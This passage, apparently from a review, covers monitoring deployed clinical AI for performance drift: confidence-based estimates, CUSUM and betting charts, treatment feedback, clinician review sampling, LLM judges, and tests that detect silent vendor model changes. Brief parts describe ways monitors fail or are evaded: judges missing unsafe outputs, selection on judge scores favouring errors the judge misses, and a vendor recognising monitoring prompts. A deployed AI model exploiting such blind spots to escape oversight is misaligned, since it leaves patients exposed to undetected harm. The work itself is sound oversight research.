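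A more useful result than an alarm would be an estimate of the model's current accuracy. Many models attach a probability to each answer, and several methods turn these probabilities into such an estimate. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, compared three:

- **Average confidence** takes the model at its word. If its average confidence is 89%, it should be right 89% of the time.
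- **Difference of confidences** starts from the accuracy on old labelled cases and subtracts the fall in average confidence since then.
- **Average thresholded confidence** (ATC) finds the confidence level that a share of old cases equal to the old accuracy exceeded. The share of new cases above that level is the new estimate.

For example, suppose a model was right on 90% of old cases.

| | Old cases | New cases | Estimated accuracy now |
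|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 94% | 89% | 89% |
| Difference of confidences | 94% | 89% | 90 − (94 − 89) = 85% |
| ATC: share of cases with confidence above 0.80 | 90% | 82% | 82% |

The estimates differ because the methods correct differently for the model's overconfidence. All three assume that confidence relates to correctness as it did before, an assumption that often fails on unfamiliar cases. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) explains that a network's probabilities reflect uncertainty between similar-looking diagnoses but capture poorly whether an input is unlike the training data. A model can therefore be wrong with high confidence about an image from a new kind of scanner.

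Flühmann and colleagues tested the methods on three large collections of chest X-rays. The estimates of accuracy were off by 0.7 percentage points on average for new images from the collection used for training, and by about 5 points for images from the other collections. In an artificial experiment, they trained a model to rely on white bars at the edges of the images, then changed how often the bars accompanied disease. The estimates fell as performance fell, but not far enough.

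Changes in prevalence caused the worst failures. If a model flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and 38% of patients are ill, as in one of the collections, then 85% of the flagged patients have the disease. If only 5% of patients are ill, 32% of those flagged have it. The model learned its probabilities when the disease was common, so they are too high for the patients it flags once the disease is rare.

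Overall accuracy is also a poor measure for rare diseases, because a model that never finds the disease can still be right almost every time. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct the model's confidence separately for each diagnosis, which also lets them estimate measures such as sensitivity. On three sets of images, one of them skin lesions from seven outside institutions, this reduced the average error in estimated sensitivity from 20 to 15 percentage points, which is still several times larger than the margins in most of the update plans and examples above. Combining several measures of confidence improved the estimates further. Li and colleagues concentrated on changes in how images are taken rather than changes in prevalence or treatment.

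### A harmful change that leaves no trace

Suppose a tool predicts heart attacks from a single blood marker. Of 1,000 patients, 500 have the marker, and 30% of those will have a heart attack, so the tool gives each of them a score of 30%. Then doctors start prescribing a preventive drug that cuts these patients' risk to 10%, while the other 500 patients' risk stays the same. The drug does not affect the marker, and the tool does not receive prescription data.

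| Patients with the marker | Before the drug | After the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 500 | 500 |
| Score | 30% | 30% |
| Heart attacks predicted | 150 | 150 |
| Heart attacks that occur, on average | 150 | 50 |

The tool now predicts three times too many heart attacks in this group, and no test that uses only its inputs and outputs can detect this. The marker is as common as before, and each score depends only on the marker, so the inputs and scores have the same distribution as before. Any test, however complicated, calculates its result from these records, so it raises an alarm exactly as often as it would if the drug did not exist. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would still raise an alarm only 5% of the time. Adding more patients would not help, because their records would follow the same distribution.

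D3M fails for the same reason, since different versions of the model disagree no more than before. Estimates based on the model's confidence also fail, because they imply that 30% of the marked patients will have a heart attack when the true figure is 10%.

*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives a realistic parallel, in which a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination would dangerously overestimate the risk of death once vaccines were widespread. In practice, such a change often leaves some trace, because vaccinated patients may arrive less ill or the record may list their vaccinations. A hospital that tracked prescriptions could see the new heart drug spreading, even though the tool does not receive prescription data. The hospital would then know that the tool needed checking, but not how inaccurate it had become.

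### What has to be assumed

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general limit on estimating a model's accuracy from unlabeled data. Suppose someone knows everything about the old cases, including their labels, and the exact distribution of the new inputs. Without further assumptions, that person can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new cases only if this knowledge leaves just one possibility for *P(Y|X)*, the probability of each answer given the input. Therefore no single method, including their own, ATC, can work for every kind of shift.

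In a second example, two assumptions lead to different answers from the same records. A device flags every patient who has a certain marker. Among 1,000 earlier patients, 200 had the disease. The marker was present in 80% of those 200 and 20% of the 800 healthy patients, for a total of 320. Now 500 of every 1,000 patients have the marker.

| | Old patients | Now, under covariate shift | Now, under label shift |
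|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 500 | 500 |
| Have the disease | 200 | 279 | 500 |
| Flagged patients who have it | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Cases missed | 40 | 29 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 72% | 80% |

Under covariate shift, more people have the marker, but a given marker result implies the same chance of disease as before. Under label shift, more people have the disease, and the disease produces the marker as often as before. The hospital's records are the same in both cases, but the number of missed patients differs more than threefold.

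Each assumption makes it possible to estimate accuracy by reweighting old labelled cases. Under covariate shift, a case gets more weight if its kind of input has become more common, and under label shift, if its diagnosis has. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) uses the first assumption to estimate how well a model performs on tabular data, because drift tests do not adequately measure the effect of a shift.

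| Assumption | What must stay the same | What a hospital can check without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The risk for each kind of input, with no new kinds appearing | Whether new kinds of input have appeared, but not whether the risk is the same |
| Label shift | How patients with and without the disease look | Whether some mixture of old ill and old healthy patients matches the new ones |
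| Reliable confidence | How often the model is right at each level of confidence | Almost nothing |

The check can rule out label shift but cannot confirm it. In the example, any share of flagged patients between 20% and 80% fits some mixture, so a share in that range would pass the check even if the actual change were covariate shift.

Knowledge of the disease can help researchers choose between the assumptions. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) classifies shifts by whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Pneumonia causes the shadows on an X-ray, so label shift is a natural assumption if an epidemic brings in more patients with the same illness. Age and smoking contribute to heart disease, so covariate shift is more natural if a clinic starts to see older patients. But neither assumption holds if a new treatment arrives at the same time.

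A hospital can look for events that would make an assumption false, such as a new drug, laboratory method or referral rule, and ask its clinicians about them. To test the assumption, it needs some labels, though perhaps not many. If 30 patients with the heart-attack marker completed follow-up after the drug arrived, about three would have had a heart attack, instead of the nine expected at the old risk of 30%. Three or fewer would occur about 1% of the time if the risk had not changed.

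### What changes with free text

Most of this evidence comes from images and tables. Kore and colleagues write that their findings still need to be tested on other kinds of data, including text. Clinical notes and conversations are open-ended, which makes them hard to monitor as well as hard to cover in a plan.

A test for shift in clinical notes must first turn each note into numbers, usually with a language model, and these numbers may reflect writing style more than medical content. If a hospital introduces a new template, every note changes and the test raises an alarm, even though the patients are the same. A test on whole notes could also easily miss a one-word change that affects only some of them, such as "has eaten lunch" becoming "has not eaten lunch", which can matter a great deal for an insulin dose.

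Rare content is also hard to detect. If one note in 1,000 begins to contain a dosing instruction that confuses the assistant, a daily sample of 200 notes would include no such note 82% of the time, and one unusual note among 200 would hardly change an average. Searching for particular words or patterns would work better, but only for problems that somebody has thought of. Covariate shift also requires that no new kinds of input appear, which is much less plausible for free text than for a form with fixed fields.

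Free-text outputs have no single score to compare or average. A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, but a low probability may mean only that the same advice could be worded in several ways. The maker of the insulin assistant can partly avoid this problem by recording structured outputs alongside the text: the suggested dose, whether the assistant refused to answer, which warnings it gave and which documents it retrieved. Ordinary tests work on these records and would show if the assistant stopped mentioning lunch, but not if it began to give a wrong reason for a normal dose.

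Judging the text itself usually requires someone to read some of it. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines a small number of true labels with many labels from an auxiliary model, and tests it on language models as well as images. Suppose the auxiliary model finds errors in 4% of 10,000 answers. Experts check 200 of those answers and find an error rate 3 percentage points higher than the auxiliary model found in the same 200. The corrected estimate for all the answers is then 7%. The method raises an alarm only when a cautious lower limit for the error rate exceeds the original rate by more than a set tolerance. It limits false alarms without assuming any particular kind of shift, which the unlabelled methods cannot do for harmful shifts in general, but it needs a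 continuing supply of expert labels.

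## Detecting shift when outcomes come late or are altered by treatment

A hospital needs labels to reliably detect a concept shift like the one that caused errors in the heart-attack tool, so it has to keep collecting them after release, even though they are imperfect.

### Where labels come from

Some labels are events that a hospital records anyway, such as deaths and readmissions. Others come from a test, such as a biopsy, or from experts who read the case. *Four things commonly spoil them.*

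- **Delay.** Nobody can score a prediction of readmission within 30 days until the 30 days are over.
- **Selective testing.** If doctors order biopsies mainly for patients whom a program flags, many of the cancers it misses never enter the records, and the program looks better than it is.
- **Definitions that depend on care.** Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used a standard definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, under which a patient counts as possibly infected only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If a hospital starts giving antibiotics more readily, recorded sepsis can rise without any rise in infections.
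- **Disagreement among experts.** In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three risk classes. Their agreement with the reference answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.15 to 0.93.

The recorded time of an event can be wrong too. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

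### Watching a stream of results

Suppose labels do arrive, at 100 a month, for a program that was wrong in 5% of cases at authorization. The hospital wants to know if the error rate rises to 10%. If it repeats an ordinary significance test after every new result, the chance of a false alarm grows. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran such a test at the 5% level on streams of non-medical data in which nothing had changed, and the test raised an alarm on 75% of them.

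A **cumulative-sum chart** (CUSUM) avoids this by adding up evidence. Each result gets a score, the logarithm of how much likelier it is at a 10% error rate than at 5%. An error scores ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05) = 0.693, and a correct result scores ln(0.90 ÷ 0.95) = −0.054. Each month the hospital updates the sum *S*:

*new S = max(0, old S + this month's total score)*.

It raises an alarm when *S* reaches 5. If the error rate stays at 5%, the average wait for a false alarm is at least *e*⁵ (about 148) months.

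A **test valid at any stopping time** works like a bet that the error rate has risen. The hospital starts with an imaginary capital *M* of 1 and updates it after each result:

*new M = old M × 2 after an error, or × 0.947 after a correct result*.

At an error rate of 5%, the bet neither gains nor loses on average, since 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1. The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the hospital checks and whenever it stops. In this run, the error rate doubles at the start of month 4.

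| Month | Errors in 100 cases | CUSUM (alarm at 5) | Capital (alarm at 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 11 | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 10 | 6.2, alarm | 3.3 |
| 7 | 10 | | 26, alarm |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in the third month after the change and the bet in the fourth. After a full year of good results, the CUSUM would still need about three months, but the bet would need about a year to win back what it had lost. The CUSUM never falls below zero, so it can always respond quickly, but it will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. Li reduces the bet's losses by setting each stake from earlier results, which keeps the stakes small while nothing looks wrong.

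Either method can track other quantities. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a CUSUM chart that tracks the difference in accuracy between male and female patients for a deployed intensive-care model. The wait for labels always adds to the time the chart takes to detect a change. With 30-day readmissions, the alarm in month 6 would instead come in month 7.

### When a good alert looks wrong

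These charts rely on the label showing what would have happened if no one had acted on the prediction. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted harm, the alert counts as false, an effect called treatment feedback.

Suppose a program flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 20 of the other 900. Doctors treat everyone flagged, and they also notice and treat 10 of the 20 patients the program missed. Treatment prevents deterioration in 80% of the treated patients who would otherwise deteriorate.

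| | If nobody were treated | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 8 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 | 12 |
| Alerts that prove correct | 40% | 8% |
| Patients without an alert who stay well | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| Share of deteriorating patients who were flagged | 67% | 40% |

The program is as accurate as before, but four-fifths of its correct alerts now look wrong. If doctors later stop responding to the alerts, the share that prove correct rises back towards 40%, and a chart would show an improvement while patients were getting worse care. Retraining on these records is also dangerous, because a model that does not account for treatment would learn that patients like the 100 are at low risk. A pre-approved plan may permit this kind of retraining.

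A prediction can also make the predicted outcome more likely. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, point out that a hospital may be more willing to readmit emergency patients whom a program has already rated as high-risk.

### Correcting for treatment

One remedy is to monitor only untreated patients, because treatment has not altered their outcomes. But these patients mostly have low predicted risks, so their overall error rate can't be used as an estimate for all patients. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) therefore compared predicted and observed risk among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. For example, about 30% of those with a predicted risk of 30% should have the event. They showed that a CUSUM on this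 comparison is valid if either of two assumptions holds.

- *Doctors' choices depend only on recorded information.* Among patients with the same score and the same recorded characteristics, those whom doctors treat would have done no worse without treatment than the others.
- *The bias stays constant.* Doctors may treat patients who look sicker in ways nobody records. Perhaps only 22% of untreated patients with a score of 30% have the event. If that gap of 8 points never changes, a rise from 22% to 32% still reveals a real rise of 10 points.

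The constant-bias assumption is most likely to fail when a program has deteriorated, which is when the assumption matters most. Doctors who suspect the deterioration may start to rely more on their own impressions, which changes whom they leave untreated. In the worst simulated case, doctors changed their behavior at the same moment as the real shift, and the power to detect the shift fell by 30%.

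Doctors' trust in the program can also hide a change. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. This delayed alarms considerably when risks had changed most among high-risk patients, because hardly any of those patients remained untreated, but it made little difference when risks had changed equally at both ends of the scale.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues also applied the method to a risk calculator for nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm for a locked version during the COVID-19 pandemic. A version that they kept retraining stayed well calibrated. For devices that update themselves, they advise using separate cases for retraining and monitoring.

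A second remedy weights each patient by the inverse of their chance of getting the treatment they got. An untreated patient who had a 20% chance of remaining untreated counts as five patients. This method fails if doctors treat everyone the program flags, because there are then no untreated flagged patients to count. Doctors are more likely to do this when the program is more accurate.

The third is randomization. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared it with ordinary data in simulations of a readmission model, where doctors could either book a follow-up appointment within five days or discharge the patient without one. With randomization, alarms came earlier when the risk had changed among patients with a follow-up appointment, but later when it had changed among patients without one, because randomization put fewer patients in that group. A chart that ignored treatment was sometimes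 the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest. The most powerful approach checked whether predicted risks had become too extreme in any subgroup. It worked about as well without randomization, but then required the assumption that doctors' choices depend only on recorded information, which nobody can verify from the data.

Randomizing a follow-up appointment is fairly easy to defend, but withholding sepsis alerts is much harder to defend. In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose the hospital hides some alerts at random, and that without an alert doctors would notice half of the flagged patients who are going to deteriorate. Then 24% of the patients whose alert was hidden would deteriorate, compared with 8% of those whose alert was shown. To estimate the 24% to within 10 points, the hospital would have to hide about 70 alerts, which would lead to about 11 extra deteriorations.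 This would directly measure the effect of the alert itself, which no other method here does.

Such a trial is easiest to justify before a hospital knows that an alert helps, or for patients whose scores are barely high enough to trigger one. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues mention randomly withholding a program's recommendations, but only "when it is deemed ethical". Withholding an alert that has been shown to save lives would seldom meet that condition.

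### Predictions made after doctors have acted

Doctors' actions can also make a program look better than it is. A sepsis program that uses data from the medical record may include the blood culture and antibiotics that a doctor has just ordered because they suspect sepsis. It can then predict sepsis accurately without giving the doctor any new information.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this for the first version of Epic's sepsis program, which the University of Michigan's hospital had silenced in 2020. They used 77,582 admissions to that hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign that doctors had recognized the problem. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

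| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged cases with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the program did slightly worse than chance. Part of the drop may have been because less data was available early in a stay.

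Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital tunes on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the definition of sepsis, and 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. These figures are not directly comparable with Kamran's because the two studies defined sepsis differently. But the new version beat the old one on the same patients at every site. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the old version.

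The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. When the researchers scored every prediction separately, only 2% to 4% of flags were followed by sepsis within four hours. A hospital can compare this year's figure with last year's only if both were calculated the same way.

Cutting off the data at the first order does not remove all the effects of clinical judgement. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that suspicion nobody has written down can still affect the inputs, for example when a worried nurse takes measurements more often. The intensive-care model in *A global log for medical AI* partly used how recently staff had ordered laboratory tests as a sign of concern. An earlier check had found only a minor effect because it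 left out times when measurements were missing. If a hospital with such a model changed its routine for ordering tests, the model's accuracy could change even if the patients did not.

### How many cases clinicians have to review

For a program that writes text or suggests doses, there is often no event to wait for, and the label has to come from a clinician who reads a sample of its outputs. Serious errors are rare, so the sample has to be large. To detect a rise from 1% to 2% with 80% power, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, the usual formula gives

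*n = ((1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 793*,

or about 800 cases. This is slightly optimistic, because errors come in whole numbers. With 800 cases, the hospital would have to raise the alarm at 14 errors to keep false alarms below 5%, and it would then detect the rise only 73% of the time. An exact test needs about 900.

At ten minutes a case, 800 reviews take 133 hours. A small hospital that reviews ten cases a week would need a year and a half, and a clinic that sees 40 patients a year with a rare disease would need 20 years. Such places can detect only large changes, such as a rise from 1% to 5%, which takes about 110 cases to detect.

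Pooling cases from several hospitals shortens the wait but can hide a local problem. If 20 hospitals contribute equal numbers of cases, each with a 1% error rate, and the rate doubles at one of them, the pooled rate rises only to 1.05%. This matters most for devices whose settings, documents or memory differ from site to site.

Reviewers' mistakes also increase the number of cases needed to detect a change. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of serious errors and wrongly mark 1% of good outputs as serious errors. When the true rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the measured rate rises only from 1.7% to 2.4%. Detecting that rise takes about 2,400 cases, three times as many as with perfect reviewers. Having a second reviewer check every suspected error would remove many of the wrong marks and add little work, since few cases would need a second review.

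### Choosing cases that are likely to be wrong

Reviewers find more errors per hour if they concentrate on doubtful cases, such as those where models disagree. Stanford HAI describes a system that compares a program for detecting brain bleeds with five other models and flags scans on which they disagree.

Suppose a program produces 10,000 outputs a month, 100 of them seriously wrong, and a second model disagrees with it on 1,000.

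| | Outputs | Serious errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Models agree | 9,000 | 40 | 0.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Detecting a doubling from 6% to 12% among the disagreements takes about 125 reviews instead of 800. But reporting 6% as the program's overall error rate would overstate it sixfold. The hospital can calculate the overall rate by weighting each group's error rate by the group's size, provided it has also reviewed some of the agreements.

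The correction removes most of the advantage of sampling by group. With 200 reviews from each group, the standard error of the overall rate is 0.46 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for 400 cases picked at random. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 9,000 agreements, where errors are hard to find however the hospital chooses its cases.

Reviewing only disagreements also misses any error that both models make. If a new treatment makes both of them wrong in the same way, errors among the cases where they agree might rise from 40 to 140. The program's error rate would double, but the rate among disagreements would stay at 6%. Targeted review can therefore catch some kinds of decline early while requiring few reviews, but a random sample has to run alongside it to catch the rest.

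### Language models as judges

A language model can also review another system's output by grading it against written criteria. *Artificial Authority* reports that one such model took 22 seconds to assess a summary of a patient's records, while physicians took about ten minutes. At 22 seconds each, the model could assess 800 summaries in about five hours.

LLM judges often agree well with clinicians when the task is narrow. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge that sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement in many settings, but agreement varied widely between tasks, criteria and models. In 13 of the 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*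 (2026), human experts did not validate the judge.

A judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss the unsafe ones. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with clinicians on 95% of them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a system that supports children's doctors. Judges asked to pass or fail answers passed 89% to 100% of those that physicians had rated unsafe. In another study it cites, judges could hardly tell a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. Such a judge would probably not notice if the insulin assistant stopped mentioning lunch.

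*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six freely downloadable models as judges of German hospital documents. Depending on the model and the prompt, the judges found 13% to 90% of the clinically harmful errors in letters to patients. When the researchers swapped the order of two discharge summaries, the judges reversed 17% to 34% of their verdicts. The judges also tended to favour summaries written by a model over those written by a person. These models were of modest size and worked in German. Stronger models may do better, but a hospital would have to test its own judge against its own clinicians to find out.

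Adding judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges each miss 20% of errors, a majority vote misses about 10% when their misses are independent, but still 20% when they all miss the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured this effect on general, non-medical data. Polling one small model five times instead of once raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of models from different companies also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

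A judge can also share errors with the system it grades, especially if both run on the same foundation model or use the same outdated protocol. The risk grows when the maker uses the judge's scores to choose between updates. Prompts that produce errors the judge misses then score well, and the maker keeps them, much as repeated use of one test set favours models that do well on it by chance. For updates under a PCCP, Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that makers document a separate clinical evaluation of any change they selected using a judge's scores.

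### Has the judge changed, or the system?

A judge is a model that its vendor can update. In one audit cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Much smaller changes can matter when errors are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs. It flags 5.9% of all outputs if 1% are wrong, and 6.7% if 2% are wrong. But if errors stay at 1% and the judge starts wrongly flagging 6% of good outputs, it flags 6.8% of all outputs, and to the hospital it would look as if errors had doubled.

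Li's solution is a fixed set of cases that people have already scored. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores one of them, and a betting test like the one described above tracks the gap between its score and the human one. The cases never change, so only a change in the judge can move the gap. A second test tracks the scores on new outputs. If the test on the fixed cases raises an alarm first, or within a set number of outputs after the second test does, the method attributes the change to the judge. The judge has to rescore the fixed cases often enough, or the method will attribute the change to the system before enough evidence has built up that the judge has changed.

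Li tested the method only on non-medical data. When Li replaced the judge with another version of the same product, the method identified a changed judge in all 60 runs. After a switch to stricter instructions, it did so in 110 of 120 runs on general chatbot answers and in all 240 runs on text summaries.

A fixed set of cases cannot show whether a judge still works on today's patients, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend also having clinicians review new cases. They propose tracking how often clinicians disagree with the judge, using a CUSUM chart. Together, the three sources narrow down the cause of a shift.

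| Judge's scores on fixed cases | Judge's scores on new cases | Errors found by clinicians in new cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Change | Steady | The judge has changed |
| Steady | Get worse | Rise | The system or its patients have changed |
| Steady | Steady | Rise | The system is making errors that the judge does not detect |
| Change | Change | Rise | The judge has changed, and so has the system or its patients |

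In the third row, only the clinicians' sample gives a warning, and the sample sizes above apply to it. If the serious errors that the judge misses rise from 1% to 2% of outputs, clinicians have to read about 800 cases to detect the increase, no matter how many the judge has scored.

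## Detecting changes inside the system

Clinicians who review a sample of outputs can tell that errors have risen, but the error count alone does not show whether the patients or the system changed. To find out which, an observer has to keep the cases the same and examine the system. What the observer can learn depends on their access. Anyone who can use the system can repeat questions and compare the answers. Someone who can read its configuration can look up what changed, and someone who has the model's weights can also compare its internal calculations.

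### Asking the same questions again

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so a difference between today's answer and last month's is weak evidence that the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a reference version and the other from an endpoint, the address at which a company serves a model. The test checks whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

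Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, which also serves to compare new patients' data with old. Here the similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the share of positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word):

*k(a, b) = positions with the same token ÷ length of the answers*.

Suppose two old answers agree at 24% of positions on average, two new answers also agree at 24%, and an old and a new answer agree at 18%. The discrepancy is 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.12. A permutation test then shows whether chance alone could explain a value that large.

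In the main experiments, the models continued 25 short Wikipedia passages, in five languages, by up to 50 tokens. Some models had been changed by watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text, or by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. With an average of ten answers per passage, or 250 in each set, the test detected these changes with a median power of 77.4% at a false alarm rate of 5%, though it was much weaker against the mildest quantization, to 16-bit numbers. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code. Retraining for one purpose can therefore show up in answers to unrelated questions, which helps an observer who does not know what the vendor was trying to change.

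In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. All the endpoints served Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven gave answers that differed from those the published weights produced at both full and 16-bit precision, and some differed as much as a different language model's answers would have.

A detected difference does not necessarily mean that quality has dropped. On programming tasks, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the size of their accuracy gap. A model with secret weights also has no independent reference, so the maker of the insulin assistant would have to collect reference answers when it validates the device, and could detect only changes made after that day.

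### Cheaper tests of identity

Before choosing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token it could produce, and some vendors report the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record these numbers. They repeat the request, average the values for each candidate token and calculate

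*S = average over tokens of |old mean − new mean|*.

If three tokens had mean values of −0.9, −1.6 and −2.4 last month and −1.1, −1.5 and −2.7 now, the differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and their average, *S*, is 0.2. The measurements must be repeated because the values fluctuate even in an unchanged model, depending on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. A permutation test again determines whether the difference exceeds this noise.

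To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. The AUC in the table is the probability that a test of an altered model gives a larger statistic than a test of the original against itself.

| Test | AUC | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
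| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Many of these alterations were far smaller than the ones Gao and colleagues used, and the smallest was a single step of fine-tuning. This difference in size helps explain the result in the last row.

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour during periods spread over more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected models with published weights. Nobody confirmed these changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspicions, two did not reply and two would not give details.

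The method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to commercial models, returned them. A vendor could also recognize the monitoring prompt and keep the answer to it constant. A change that only shortens long answers may leave the first token unchanged.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes using only the text of a model's answers. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much answers vary, to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. Most prompts then produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost equally likely, and tiny numerical fluctuations determine which one the model picks. Even a slight change to the weights tends to make one of them clearly more likely, and the model then picks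 it every time. To find such prompts, the researchers send many short ones three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints.

A simplified version of the test shows why so few questions are enough. If two tokens are equally likely, three runs of one prompt all give the same token with probability 2 × (½)³, or 1 in 4. In an unchanged model, five such prompts all do this with probability

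*(¼)⁵ = 1 in 1,024*,

whereas after a change that breaks all five ties they always do. A maker that used this rule once a day would get a false alarm about every three years, but one that used it every hour would get eight or nine a year.

The researchers' own test, which scores the answers less crudely, reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly testing that cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed that one occurred when the provider, Together AI, redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one, so software that still requested the old model by name would have received answers from the new one.

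The maker of the insulin assistant can run these tests directly on its vendor's endpoint. The hospital usually sees only the finished assistant, which adds its own instructions, documents and notes to every question, so a difference in the answers could come from any of these additions.

### Running the approval tests every night

The tests above can detect almost any change, but they do not measure harm. Re-benchmarking measures harm, at least on the cases tested. The maker reruns the deployed system on a fixed test set and compares the score with the one it got at approval. For the insulin assistant, this might mean running 300 old cases through the whole device every night and counting the doses that agree with the specialists'.

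Fixed cases make the comparison more precise because the score no longer depends on which patients happen to arrive. Suppose the assistant always gets 260 of the 300 cases right and 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. Its score averages 90% and typically varies by about 0.7 percentage points from night to night. With 300 new patients each night, it would vary by about 1.7 points. A real drop of three points would stand out after a single night on the fixed set.

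But a steady score is evidence only about conditions like those in the test, and several kinds of change can escape it:

- *Rare cases.* If one patient in 1,000 has a condition that the updated model handles badly, a random set of 300 cases has a 74% chance of containing no such patient. If it contains one, that failure lowers the score by only a third of a point. The maker can add rare cases on purpose, but only the kinds it thinks of.
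- *Long conversations.* An update might make the assistant forget, after 20 exchanges, that a patient is fasting before surgery. Test cases with one question and one answer would not reveal this.
- *Accumulated memory.* To make the results comparable, the maker starts each test with an empty memory. The test therefore leaves out everything the assistant has stored since the hospital began using it.
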